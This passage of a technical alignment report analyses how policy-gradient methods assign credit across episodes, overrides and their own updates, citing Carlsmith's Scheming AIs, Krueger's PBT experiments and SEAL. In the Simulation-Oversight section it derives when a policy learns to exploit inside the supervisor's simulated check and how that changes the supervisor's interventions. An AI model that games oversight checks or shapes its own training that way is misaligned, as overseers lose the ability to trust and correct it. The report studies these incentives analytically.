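This report has so far assumed that an episode ends where its return ends, but people don't always use the word that way. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two meanings. The *intuitive episode* is any natural-seeming unit that ends with a reward and that the developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with a user. The *incentivised episode* is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for not optimising. By definition, training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after the incentivised episode.

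The incentivised episode can't be longer than the training run. If training lasts from January to July, an action's effects in August can't influence any gradient. The episode can be much shorter than the run, but it can also be longer than the unit the developers have in mind. In Carlsmith's example, a language model learns to predict text. Training rewards a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, for computations at one word that help it predict later words. The incentivised episode is therefore longer than a single next-word prediction, even if someone calls each prediction an episode.

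RL², another meta-learning method Stadie and colleagues worked with, shows the same mismatch in reinforcement learning. It gives a network with memory several attempts at a task and computes the policy gradient from the returns of all the attempts. Each attempt looks like an episode, but the incentivised episode is the whole series. Stadie and colleagues made a version that sets the reward for some early attempts to zero when computing the gradient, so the network gets credit for those attempts only through their effect on later rewards. This version reached the best final score on their grid world, while the plain version tended to find one goal square and then stop exploring. The policy doesn't influence its own update in either version, because only the network's memory changes between attempts and its parameters stay fixed.

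Carlsmith describes a game for testing whether ordinary training rewards sacrifices across episodes. Each day is an intuitive episode in which an agent chooses between 1 point for itself (defecting) and 10 points for the next day's agent (cooperating). Simple policy-gradient agents learned to defect in a test of this type by Krueger and colleagues.

Carlsmith raised a doubt about the reason for this. Suppose half the days are good ones, on which the agent receives the previous day's gift of 10, and suppose training reinforces actions according to how far the reward exceeds expectations. The reward on good days exceeds expectations by a wide margin, so he wondered whether training might reinforce the policies that lead to good days, though he said he was unsure of the details.

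Under REINFORCE, yesterday's gift doesn't change the average direction of the updates, provided that the baseline is the same for both actions. With both actions equally likely, the expected reward, used here as the baseline, is 5.5. On a good day, cooperating earns 10 and defecting earns 11, which are 4.5 and 5.5 above the baseline. Training reinforces whichever action the agent takes, but defecting slightly more. On a bad day, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1, which are 5.5 and 4.5 below the baseline, so training discourages both actions, but cooperating slightly more. On either kind of day, the average update is 0.25 away from cooperation. The gift does make individual updates larger and noisier, so a single run might learn to cooperate by chance.

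### Ignoring an effect and having none

Abram Demski calls this pattern *partial agency*, meaning optimisation that works through some of its effects and ignores others. Programmers produce it deliberately with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating derivatives. In the comments on *IID vs Myopia*, Demski listed stop-gradients among the examples of partial agency, along with algorithms that don't look ahead. REINFORCE behaves as though there were a stop-gradient between the first episode's data and the second episode's reward.

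Demski first explained the pattern for supervised learning and thought reinforcement learning was different, because it tracks how useful a strategy is over time and can therefore coordinate with itself. This difference holds only within a single return. If each game of chess is a separate episode, REINFORCE credits an opening move for a win forty moves later, but not for a win in the next game.

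*IID vs Myopia* also corrects Demski's first account, which confused episodes that don't affect one another with learners that ignore such effects. If every game of chess starts from the same position against the same opponent, a policy's moves in one game can improve its results in later games only through its own updates. If episodes affect one another, a learner can still optimise each one as though they didn't. Demski describes this by weighting each pair of a decision and a reward. In *episodic myopia*, Demski's term, the weight is 1 if both belong to the same episode and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE with a Monte Carlo return uses these weights whether or not the episodes are connected.

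Such training also discourages a model from shaping later episodes when doing so lowers its reward in the current one. In the 2019 discussion, Dai argued on these grounds that gradient descent should gradually remove any tendency to trade current performance for future performance. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that training applies no discount between episodes, so a model might extend its planning past a boundary that exists only in the training code. Dai's argument is sound where the trade-off comes up in training. If it never comes up, or if the influence doesn't lower current reward, as with the robot's charging, the gradient neither encourages nor discourages that influence.

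### Where the view needs qualifying

Christiano described ordinary algorithms as treating the initial conditions of each episode as fixed. If earlier episodes change where later ones start, that assumption is false, and "maximising reward per episode" describes the result poorly. In Carlsmith's game, an agent that cooperates half the time averages 5.5 points a day. REINFORCE steadily makes it defect, and the average falls to 1. Each update improves the day's reward given how the day began, but the starting conditions get worse. The view's claim about what training maximises therefore holds only when episodes don't affect later start states, though its claim about how training assigns credit holds even in this game.

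Even the claim about credit depends on returns ending before the update. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* discusses how policy gradients might work without episodes. The algorithm can assign each reward to every earlier action, and with enough experience the wrongly assigned rewards average out as noise. Demski suspected that this still requires the learner to return to the same situations repeatedly.

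If such an algorithm updates the policy as it goes along, its actions receive credit for rewards that come after an update. Suppose 90% of the credit carries over from one episode to the next. Action *y* from the earlier example then counts for 2.7 points and *x* for 1, so training favours *y*. It would favour *y* as long as more than a third of the credit carried over. The cross-update term has returned, although nobody set out to add it, because the sum of rewards now includes rewards from after the update.

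A reward given before the update can also reflect a prediction of what will happen after it. Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who is very good at predicting an action's consequences and immediately rewards the model for the ones she expects. If she gives *y* 3 points on the first day because she expects its data to be useful, plain REINFORCE will learn to choose *y*. Carlsmith leaves such predictions out of his definition of the incentivised episode, which covers only consequences that have already occurred when the gradient responds to them. A learned critic also supplies predictions, and some critics' predictions extend past the update.

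## The view that on-policy learning accounts for changes to its own behaviour

According to the on-policy view, an algorithm trained on what a policy actually does will account for anything that changes what the policy does. Langlois and Everitt showed with tabular learners that this is not true in general, but they did not classify REINFORCE, for which the view seems most plausible. If something interferes with the robot's later actions, the Monte Carlo return already reflects any resulting loss of reward.

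In the whisky grid, the robot decides whether to step onto the flask before the whisky affects its actions. Episodes in which it drinks have far lower returns, so REINFORCE should learn to walk around the flask. By the same reasoning, REINFORCE should learn to press the button in the off-switch grid, as the policy-gradient method A2C did.

This argument doesn't specify which action the REINFORCE formula uses when something overrides the policy. The formula multiplies the return by the gradient of an action's log-probability, and that action could be either the one the policy chose or the one that replaced it.

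### Four ways of crediting an action

Suppose the policy picks action *b* in state *s*, but action *a* takes effect. Training code can credit either action, and if it credits *a*, it can also weight the update. The derivations here start from the definition of the policy gradient, except where a source is named.

The simplest rule credits the intended action, *b*. Assume that the override depends on the policy only through the action that the policy sampled. The drunk robot fits this assumption, because its chance of moving in a random direction is the same however confident the policy was. The probability of a whole episode is then proportional to

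$$\prod_t \pi_\theta(b_t \mid s_t)\; m(a_t \mid b_t, s_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where *m* is the chance that *a* takes effect when the policy intended *b*, and *T* is the chance of each next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and θ appears only in the π terms. The gradient therefore consists of the terms that REINFORCE computes for the intended actions, and the update follows the true gradient of the reward the robot receives, overrides included. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis of the modified-action model, draws the override in a similar way, as a chance variable between the agent's decision and the next state.

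The code might instead credit the executed action, *a*, with no weighting. The average update in a state is then

$$\sum_a P_A(a \mid \pi, s)\, Q(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return once *a* has been executed. This is biased. The formula for the log-probability gradient assumes that actions occur as often as π says, and the override makes them occur as often as *P*<sub>A</sub> says.

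Multiplying the update by the importance ratio π(*a* | *s*)/*P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*) can correct the frequencies. *P*<sub>A</sub> then cancels from the sum for the current action but remains in *Q*, because the returns still include later overrides. The update therefore favours the action that would be best if it took effect now and overrides continued afterwards. This is the empirical policy value objective, which Empirical Sarsa solves, so this version of REINFORCE should have a state incentive and no policy incentive.

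The fourth rule multiplies together the ratios for every action in the episode. This reweights each episode to count as much as it would without overrides, so the average update is the gradient of return in the unmodified problem. With this rule, REINFORCE ignores modifications, as Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do.

| Action credited | Importance ratio | What the average update follows | Drinks the whisky? |
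|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | none | true gradient, if the override acts only through the sampled action | no |
| Executed | none | a biased direction | no |
| Executed | for that action | empirical policy value | no |
| Executed | for the whole episode | return without modifications | yes |

Both ratios work only if *P*<sub>A</sub> gives some probability to every action the policy might intend, and whole-episode ratios quickly become extreme. Suppose the drunk robot's move is replaced nine times in ten by a direction chosen at random from four, so it moves in its intended direction 32.5% of the time. If the policy is nearly certain about each move, the robot makes three intended moves in a row in only about 3.4% of attempts. The ratios give those attempts a weight of about 29 and the rest almost no weight. The average is correct, but estimating it may take a very large number of episodes.

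All four rules learn from fresh episodes generated by the current policy, so they are equally on-policy by the usual definition. Ordinary code stores the action it sampled and passes it to the environment, so it credits the intended action if the override happens inside the environment. A small change to the logging code, like the one that made Rainbow ignore the off-switch, can make it credit the executed action instead. Language-model training can have a related mismatch when the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute different probabilities.

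### An inverted two-armed bandit

Three of the rules lead to the same behaviour in the whisky grid, but to different behaviour in a one-step problem where the override affects the choice itself.

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the policy chooses the good arm with probability *p*, but the machine always executes the opposite arm. The average reward is then 1 − *p*, so the policy does best by always choosing the bad arm. If the policy has a single parameter θ and *p* = σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − *p* for choosing the good arm and −*p* for choosing the bad one.

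The policy gets a reward of 1 only when it picks the bad arm, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. If the code credits the intended action, the average update is (1 − *p*) × 1 × (−*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*). This is the true gradient, the derivative of the average reward 1 − *p* with respect to θ, so the average reward rises towards 1.

If the code credits the executed action, the same reward counts in favour of the good arm. The average update is (1 − *p*) × 1 × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*)². This is always positive, so *p* rises towards 1 and the average reward falls to 0. Adding the importance ratio, *p*/(1 − *p*), changes the update to *p*(1 − *p*), which is the gradient for a machine that works properly. This update also drives the average reward to 0. With only one action per episode, the last two rules in the table are the same.

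So a learner can train entirely on its own current behaviour, see every reward it actually gets, and steadily make those rewards worse.

The unweighted rule also lets a baseline change the average direction of the update, which subtracting a constant from all rewards should not do. If the arms give rewards of −1 and −2 instead of 1 and 0, the average unweighted update becomes 2*p*² − (1 − *p*)². This is positive when *p* is above about 0.41 and negative below it, so a policy that starts at 0.5 learns to get the worse reward, and one that starts at 0.3 learns to get the better one. The change does not affect the intended-action rule or the ratio-weighted rule.

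### Masks, shields and projections

Engineers routinely override a policy's actions to enforce the rules of a game or keep a robot within safe limits, and several later papers analyse how this affects policy gradients. These papers mostly confirm the derivations above, in settings where the override depends on the policy only through the current action.

Game-playing systems often use *invalid action masking*, which gives forbidden actions a probability of practically zero and rescales the rest. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the usual implementation yields the policy gradient of the masked policy. It credits the executed action, but with the gradient of the probability that the action really had:

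$$G\, \nabla_\theta \log P_A(a \mid \pi_\theta, s)$$

This is an unbiased alternative to crediting the intended action. In the inverted bandit, the good arm is executed with probability 1 − *p*, and the gradient of log(1 − *p*) is −*p*, so the average update is again −*p*(1 − *p*). But the programmer has to know *P*<sub>A</sub> and be able to differentiate it.

Huang and Ontañón also tested a "naive" version that samples from the masked policy but updates with the unmasked probabilities, which is the unweighted executed-action rule. In their example, four actions have equal scores, each gives a reward of 1, and the mask forbids one of them. The true gradient is zero because every allowed action gives the same reward. The naive update still lowers the forbidden action's score by 0.25 on average and raises each of the others by about 0.08. If every reward were −1, it would raise the forbidden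 action's score instead.

This bias does limited damage, because the mask prevents the forbidden action whatever its score. Huang and Ontañón trained PPO to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. On the largest map, naive masking took 49% of the training budget to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking, and ended with nearly the same return. On the smallest map, naive masking scored higher, about 60 against 40. The bias does much more damage in the inverted bandit, because the policy can still choose the wrongly credited action.

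Removing the mask from policies trained with the correct version cut their returns on the two larger maps from 40 to about 17. The correct gradient for a masked action's score is zero, so training had not taught those policies to avoid invalid actions themselves. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) reports that when a network trained without a mask learns to avoid an action in states where it is invalid, shared features can also suppress that action in states where it is valid.

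For robots with continuous controls, a common safeguard replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, worked out the policy gradient for this case. Many unsafe commands end up at the same point on the edge of the safe range, so the executed command has no ordinary probability density there, and its log-probability gradient is hard to define. They showed that the code can avoid this problem by following the intended-action rule, which uses the log-probability of the original sample together with the advantage of the command actually applied. They extended the result to more complex safeguards whose criterion for choosing a safe command doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, and noted that other safeguards require more elaborate methods.

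In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compared treating such a safeguard as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. They proved that for methods such as A2C, which sample actions at random and learn a critic that values states, both versions make identical updates at every step if they start from the same parameters. Virtual and Empirical Sarsa differ because Sarsa has to look up a value for either the intended or the executed next action. A2C credits the original sample in both versions, and its critic learns from the states and rewards that follow.

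Markgraf and colleagues also explain why such training may not teach a policy to stay within the limits. If a motor's safe maximum is 5, commands of 6 and 9 both become 5 and earn the same reward, so the return does not favour 6 over 9. Engineers often add a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which directly discourages commands that need correcting. Without this penalty, REINFORCE discourages those commands only where the corrections lower the return.

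Other designs explicitly choose which action to credit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a program called a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The learner can update its estimate for the safe replacement and also assign the resulting reward to the unsafe action it first chose. Unsafe actions may then remain in the learned policy, so the shield has to stay on after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) differentiates the shielded policy, as masking does, and adds a separate loss for unsafe behaviour. The extra loss is needed because the shield can still let through a rewarding but unsafe policy when the shield's safety estimates are uncertain.

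### Overrides that respond to the policy's probabilities

The intended-action rule gives the true gradient only if the override reacts to nothing about the policy except the sampled action. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a problem that breaks this condition. Their "inverting bandit" has three arms that pay 1, 0 and −1, and it favours the arms that the policy considers least likely:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi) = \frac{e^{-3\pi(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-3\pi(a')}}$$

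The table shows the average final policies and their expected rewards.

| Algorithm | Arm paying 1 | Arm paying 0 | Arm paying −1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and both Sarsas | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategies | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.54 |

The tabular algorithms learned to choose the best-paying arm, which the machine then hardly ever executed. Evolution strategies put most of the probability on the worst arm, so the machine executed the best one more often. REINFORCE did slightly worse than the tabular algorithms. Langlois and Everitt stated that REINFORCE can be shown to behave differently from the other algorithms, but left a precise characterisation to future work.

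It would be tempting to conclude that REINFORCE converges to an even mix of the first two arms, but the plain update rule doesn't stop there. At probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the machine executes the arms with probabilities of about 0.154, 0.154 and 0.691, and the average reward is −0.54. If the code credits executed actions without weighting, the average update to each arm's score is

$$P_A(i)\,R_i - \pi(i)\,\mathbb{E}[R]$$

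This comes to +0.42 for the first arm, +0.27 for the second and −0.69 for the third. The first arm gains on the second, so its probability should keep rising. A baseline would not change that, because the machine executes the first two arms equally often, so the baseline shifts both scores by the same amount. The same calculation favours the first arm at every mixture of the first two, which suggests that plain REINFORCE would reach the same reward as the tabular algorithms, −0.46.

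Several things could explain the discrepancy. Training may have stopped early, or the code may have used another form of the update; Langlois and Everitt list agents and settings only for the other four algorithms. The reported probabilities are averages over many runs, so if about half the runs had settled on each of the first two arms, the average would look like an even mix. The result is evidence that REINFORCE failed to find the high-reward policy, but it doesn't prove that training converges to the reported policy.

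The true gradient points the other way. At the same probabilities, it lowers the first arm's score by about 0.12 and raises the second's by the same amount, because the machine executes the first arm more often when the policy makes it less likely. Crediting an intended action would not recover this gradient. The machine draws its arm based on the policy's probabilities, regardless of which intended action was sampled, so the reward is independent of the intended action and the average update is zero.

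### REINFORCE in Simulation-Oversight

In the Simulation-Oversight environment, the supervisor checks what the policy would do in Sim before deciding whether to let it act in Real. Langlois and Everitt did not report a REINFORCE run there, but the update rule supports a prediction, assuming that the policy has separate parameters for each state and that the code credits intended actions.

In Sim, Exploit earns 1 and Complete earns 0. Each episode visits only Sim or Real, so rewards earned in Real are never credited to a choice made in Sim. REINFORCE therefore learns to Exploit in Sim. Even when the policy usually chooses Real, it keeps visiting Sim because each episode has a one-in-ten chance of ending up in the place it didn't choose.

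As the policy becomes more likely to Exploit in Sim, the supervisor intervenes more often in Real. Let *q* be the probability of Exploit in Sim, and suppose that the policy always intends to Exploit in Real and never chooses Abort. Reaching Real is then worth 3(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 3 − 6*q*, and reaching Sim is worth *q*, so Sim is worth more once *q* passes 3/7. The Monte Carlo return for the initial choice includes this later reward. When *q* is close to 1, choosing Sim returns 0.6 on average and choosing Real returns −2.6, so REINFORCE should learn to choose Sim.

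This is the policy that Empirical Sarsa learned, so REINFORCE has the state incentive here but not the policy incentive.

The missing part of the gradient can be calculated. If a fraction *f* of episodes reach Real, the average return is *f*(3 − 6*q*) + (1 − *f*)*q*, and its derivative with respect to *q* is

$$(1 - f) - 6f$$

REINFORCE computes only the first part, the reward for exploiting in Sim, and omits the second, the harm that exploiting in Sim does to episodes in Real. When half the episodes reach Real, the full derivative is −2.5, but REINFORCE follows +0.5 and moves in the wrong direction. After the policy has settled on Sim, *f* is 0.1 and the full derivative is +0.3. By then, even following the exact gradient would increase exploiting in Sim, so correcting the formula late in training would not lead to the policy that evolution strategies found.

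Other ways of crediting actions change part of this prediction. With ratios for the whole episode, REINFORCE optimises the unmodified problem, where choosing Real and exploiting everywhere averages 2.8, compared with 1.2 for choosing Sim. It should choose Real, as Q-learning did. If the programmer could differentiate *P*<sub>A</sub>, including its dependence on behaviour in Sim, the formula used for masking would add the missing part and restore the policy incentive. The supervisor in this environment would have reason to keep its checking procedure out of the gradient.

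### Gradients for environments that react to the policy

The same omission occurs outside safety research. The environment can react to a policy as a whole, as when a bank's lending policy changes the finances of future applicants, or when drivers learn that a self-driving car yields easily and begin to cut in front of it. *Performative* reinforcement learning is the study of such cases.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derived the full gradient, which contains the classical term, a term for how changes to the policy shift the rewards, and a term for how they shift the transitions between states. REINFORCE computes only the classical term. An override that reads the whole policy fits this framework if we treat the override as part of the environment's response to the intended action. In Simulation-Oversight, the −6*f* is then a reward-shift term. Basu and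 colleagues describe their algorithm as the first policy-gradient method designed to account for the environment's reactions to the policy, and in their experiments it earned higher returns than existing methods that omit the two extra terms.

A learner without those terms might converge to what Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a *performatively stable* policy, one that no other policy can beat in the environment it has itself brought about. They proved that repeated retraining, or repeated gradient steps, converges to such a policy for a regularised version of the problem, if the environment doesn't react too strongly. Their proof doesn't cover ordinary REINFORCE, but the concept fits the prediction above. Choosing Sim and exploiting there is stable because it is the best response to a supervisor who always intervenes in Real. The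 policy that evolution strategies found is better but unstable, because if the supervisor never intervened, completing the task in Sim would give up a point.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, reached a similar conclusion for algorithms that learn action values. If such a learner settles on a policy, every action the policy takes must be the best available given that policy. They left policy gradients for future work, but one of their examples is simple enough to check. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts your choice and fills a box accordingly. If the policy takes only that box with probability *p*, that action earns 10*p* on average, and taking both boxes earns 5 more. The policy's average reward is 5 + 5*p*, so it does best by always taking one box. But REINFORCE compares the actions' rewards under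 the current policy, where taking both boxes always earns more, so its average update is −5*p*(1 − *p*), whereas the true gradient is +5*p*(1 − *p*). It learns to take both boxes and earns 5 instead of 10.

The omission doesn't always reverse the direction of the update. In another of their examples, the policy picks one of two cities, and someone who knows its probabilities tries to meet it there. The policy earns 10 if they end up in different cities, so the expected reward for each city is 10 times the policy's probability of choosing the other. REINFORCE moves towards an even mix, which is optimal, although its average update is exactly half the true gradient.

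### Where an own update falls

Updating the policy's parameters raises fewer problems for credit assignment than an override does. The executed action is still the intended one, so the four rules coincide if the code uses the policy's action probabilities from when it acted. The remaining question is whether the return includes rewards from after the update.

If the delivery robot's return covers two days, with an adjustment overnight, REINFORCE credits the first day's choice with both days' points, so it favours practising. The on-policy view is right in this case because, as its defenders argue, the return includes the consequences of the changed behaviour. With one-day returns, the data are just as on-policy, but the within-episode view is right.

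Even with the two-day return, REINFORCE has only a state incentive. Its update rule treats the overnight adjustment as fixed, as it does the supervisor's check in Simulation-Oversight. The rule therefore does not reward starting parameters that would improve more from the same data.

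## The view that selection across updates rewards self-influence

An *outer loop* can still reward parameters that improve more from the same data. It lets several learners act and update for a while, then copies or adjusts them according to their results. Each learner's own updates form the *inner loop*.

Suppose a company runs many delivery robots. Half take the new route with probability 0.9 each day and half with probability 0.1, and the overnight updates barely change these probabilities. After the second day, the company copies the robots that earned 7 points that day. A robot earns 7 only if it took the new route on both days, so 81% of the first half qualify and 1% of the second half, a ratio of 81 to 1. The second day's choice accounts for a factor of nine, and ordinary reinforcement would favour that choice too. The first day's choice accounts for the other factor of nine, and it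 helped only by producing a better update. The company's selection rewards that effect on the update, while REINFORCE with one-day episodes gives no credit for it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of an outer loop in the small game mentioned earlier. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot see. Its rewards are:

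| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The agent is meant to maximize only its current reward, so an algorithm passes the test if its agents learn to defect.

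The inner loop used REINFORCE with a discount of 0 to train a single parameter that sets the probability of defecting. It passed the test when run without the outer loop.

In this game the agent influences its next reward through the environment, while the delivery robot does so through its own parameters. Both cases pose the same credit-assignment problem, because the benefit arrives after an update. An outer loop that selects only on results will reward either kind of influence.

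### Population-based training

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training* (PBT), which runs many learners in parallel and tunes settings such as the learning rate during training. After a fixed number of inner steps, called the interval, PBT ranks the learners by performance, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to all the learners' settings. It copies parameters as well as settings, so it can select directly for a behaviour. In this experiment, performance was the reward on the last step of the interval.

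Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners. The agents often learned to cooperate when populations were large and intervals were short. A larger population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative agents, and a shorter interval gives PBT more chances to copy them.

PBT led to cooperation even when the interval was one step and each score covered a single reward. In an example from the paper that helps explain this, five agents always cooperate, each earning 0, until agent 1 switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over agent 2. On the next step, agent 2 earns 1/2 because its environment still reflects its earlier cooperation, but agent 1 earns −1/2. PBT then copies agent 2 over agent 1, which changes nothing because both already defect.

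Under the reward table, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so PBT begins to overwrite the defectors with cooperators. An agent that has just become a cooperator earns −1 for one step, because its predecessor defected, but PBT can only replace it with another cooperator. Within a few steps all five cooperate again.

Krueger and colleagues suspected two mechanisms were involved, and tested each with an algorithm that lacked the other. To isolate the effect of a longer time scale, they replaced PBT with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the parameters to maximise total reward over the interval. This led to cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Constant cooperation over ten steps loses 5 points and gains 9 within the interval, while over one step it loses half a point and gains nothing.

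That result fits the within-episode view if we count the outer loop's interval as the episode. The one-step PBT result is different, because no score includes the later benefit of the action being scored. But a learner's parameters usually survive from one step to the next, so a learner that starts from a good state probably has a cooperative policy. PBT selects for that correlation. It resembles Ofer's algorithm, which replaced the parameters of any model that failed.

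### Cooperation without an outer loop

To isolate the correlation, Krueger and colleagues used a Q-learning agent with a discount of 0 and no outer loop. The agent estimates each action's value as the average reward that action has earned so far. It usually takes the action with the higher average but picks at random on 10% of steps. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

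Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it half a point more than cooperating. The averages don't show this because they pool rewards from periods when the agent behaved differently. Most acts of cooperation in a cooperative period follow another one and earn 0, while most defections in a period of defection follow another defection and earn −1/2. Over a whole run, the two actions can therefore look about equally good. This would not happen if the policy never changed, because the agent sees nothing before it acts, so its successive actions would be independent.

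In the cooperative runs, the estimates for cooperating and defecting both hovered around −0.07. The rewards may explain why they stayed close. While the agent is mostly cooperating, its random defections usually earn 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect regularly. It earns 1/2 the first time and mostly −1/2 after that, so the estimate for defecting soon falls and the agent goes back to cooperating.

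This happened only with a special initialisation. The researchers gave the agent an invented memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −1/2, and set its starting state as though it had just cooperated. Without such an initialisation, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm can cooperate with no outer loop and no credit for later reward, but it gives little reason to expect this from Q-learning in general. The explanation does not apply to plain REINFORCE, because it does not keep running averages of old rewards.

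### Context swapping and its limits

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. Several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, changing places after every step. An agent that cooperates then loses half a point and gives a full point to the next learner in that copy, which is one of its competitors. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the learners are compared.

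Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop and kept Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. It worked less well for small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and a one-step interval, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where a small neural network learned by supervised learning to predict which articles users would click. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. The researchers ran 20 learners both with PBT, which copied the most accurate ones every ten steps, and without it. PBT raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, PBT caused more drift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was lower.

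Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift under PBT, and it hampered learning without PBT. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuited to this environment because the copies diverge, so what works in one may not work in another.

Swapping would not help with the delivery robots, because it separates learners only from the changes they have made to their environment, and a robot that has practised keeps the skill in its own parameters. If the company moved every robot to an identical city each night, those that had practised would still earn 7 the next day.

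### Training that rewards influence openly

Some training methods reward influence on an update by design. The closest to this report's subject is SEAL, a system that rewards a language model for the results of its own fine-tuning (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Adapting Language Models*). Given a passage of text, the model writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. The training code fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the self-edit and tests the copy on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. The original model then trains on the self-edits that worked best.

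After two rounds of this training, copies fine-tuned on the passage and a self-edit answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.7% when the untrained model wrote the self-edits and 33.5% when the copies trained on the passage alone. So reinforcement learning taught the model to write text that improved its own update.

SEAL's gradient credits the self-edit with reward earned after the update, which is the cross-update term that REINFORCE lacks. It omits the pass-back term because it treats the reward as a constant with respect to the model's parameters. The reward depends only on how one copy of the model performs after one fine-tuning. It doesn't reward a self-edit for shaping the outer update, which changes the original model, and it doesn't account for later fine-tuning. When Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of self-edits to the same model, its performance on earlier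 passages gradually declined.

Other systems reward a model for shaping a different model's update. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, trained two language models from the same starting point. A generator writes questions and reference answers based on textbook passages, and a solver learns by reinforcement learning to answer them. The generator's reward for a question *q* with reference answer *a* is

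$$s(q, a) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta J(\theta),\; \Gamma(q, a)\big)$$

Here θ is the solver's parameters and *J* is its score on the kind of task the researchers care about. They estimate *J* from 800 fixed questions. Γ is the direction in which training on the generated question would move θ. The reward is positive if moving in that direction would improve the solver and negative if it would make the solver worse.

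This reward accounts for only the next solver update, and the code calculates it before that update happens. A question that did harm at first but helped ten updates later would therefore score badly. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter solver's average accuracy on a set of general reasoning tests rose from 34.4% to 40.6%. Chen and colleagues also found that an 8-billion-parameter generator trained this way taught mathematics and coding better than a 32-billion-parameter generator without this training. The generator's own updates use an ordinary policy gradient, which gives no credit for how its questions affect its own parameters.

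The reward can also represent the result of a whole training run. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing every proposal would cost too much, so the reward is a second language model's prediction of the gain, based on records of real experiments. When the records stayed fixed, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance, because training favoured proposals that it overrated. The researchers ran some of the highest-rated proposals from time to time and added the results to the records. The trained model then made better proposals on unfamiliar tasks than GPT-6-sol, a stronger general-purpose model.

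In games with several learners, a policy may gain by shaping how the others learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* describes a method that trains an agent on reward from a whole series of episodes. The other players update after each episode, while the agent keeps its parameters fixed until the series ends.

The paper also shows that such a reward can easily get lost in a batch. If another player learns from *B* games at once, a single action changes that player's update by only about 1/*B*. The correct gradient therefore credits each action with the average later reward across all *B* games. It sums these contributions, because averaging them would make the signal vanish in a large batch. The same arithmetic should apply to a model's own updates. The policy that wrote all thousand responses in a batch has a lot of influence on the next update, even though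 each response has very little.

A method called "learning-aware" may have a shorter horizon than the name suggests. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a task in which agents share one key. Each agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and all of them earn a larger one if every door opens, so each must drop the key after using it. The others cannot see who left it. Policy-gradient agents could learn to drop the key if they received a record of their own last action, but their success varied widely.

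Malenfant and Richards derived a correction based on how one agent's parameters affect the other's gradient for the shared reward. A "self correction", which replaces the other agent's parameters with the agent's own, reduced the variation in success the most. However, all the rewards in the task fall within one episode of at most 150 steps. The correction changes how the agent learns from those rewards, but it does not credit any action with reward that comes after the agent's own update.

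### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies, like PBT, compare whole sets of parameters, and researchers have recently applied them to large language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 versions of a model for each update by adding random noise to all its parameters, then scored each version. On an arithmetic puzzle, this method raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement-learning baseline reached 32.5%.

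Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, extended the method to models with 32 billion parameters. They found that it beat reinforcement learning when a model had several attempts at a mathematics problem. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes how to use populations orders of magnitude larger.

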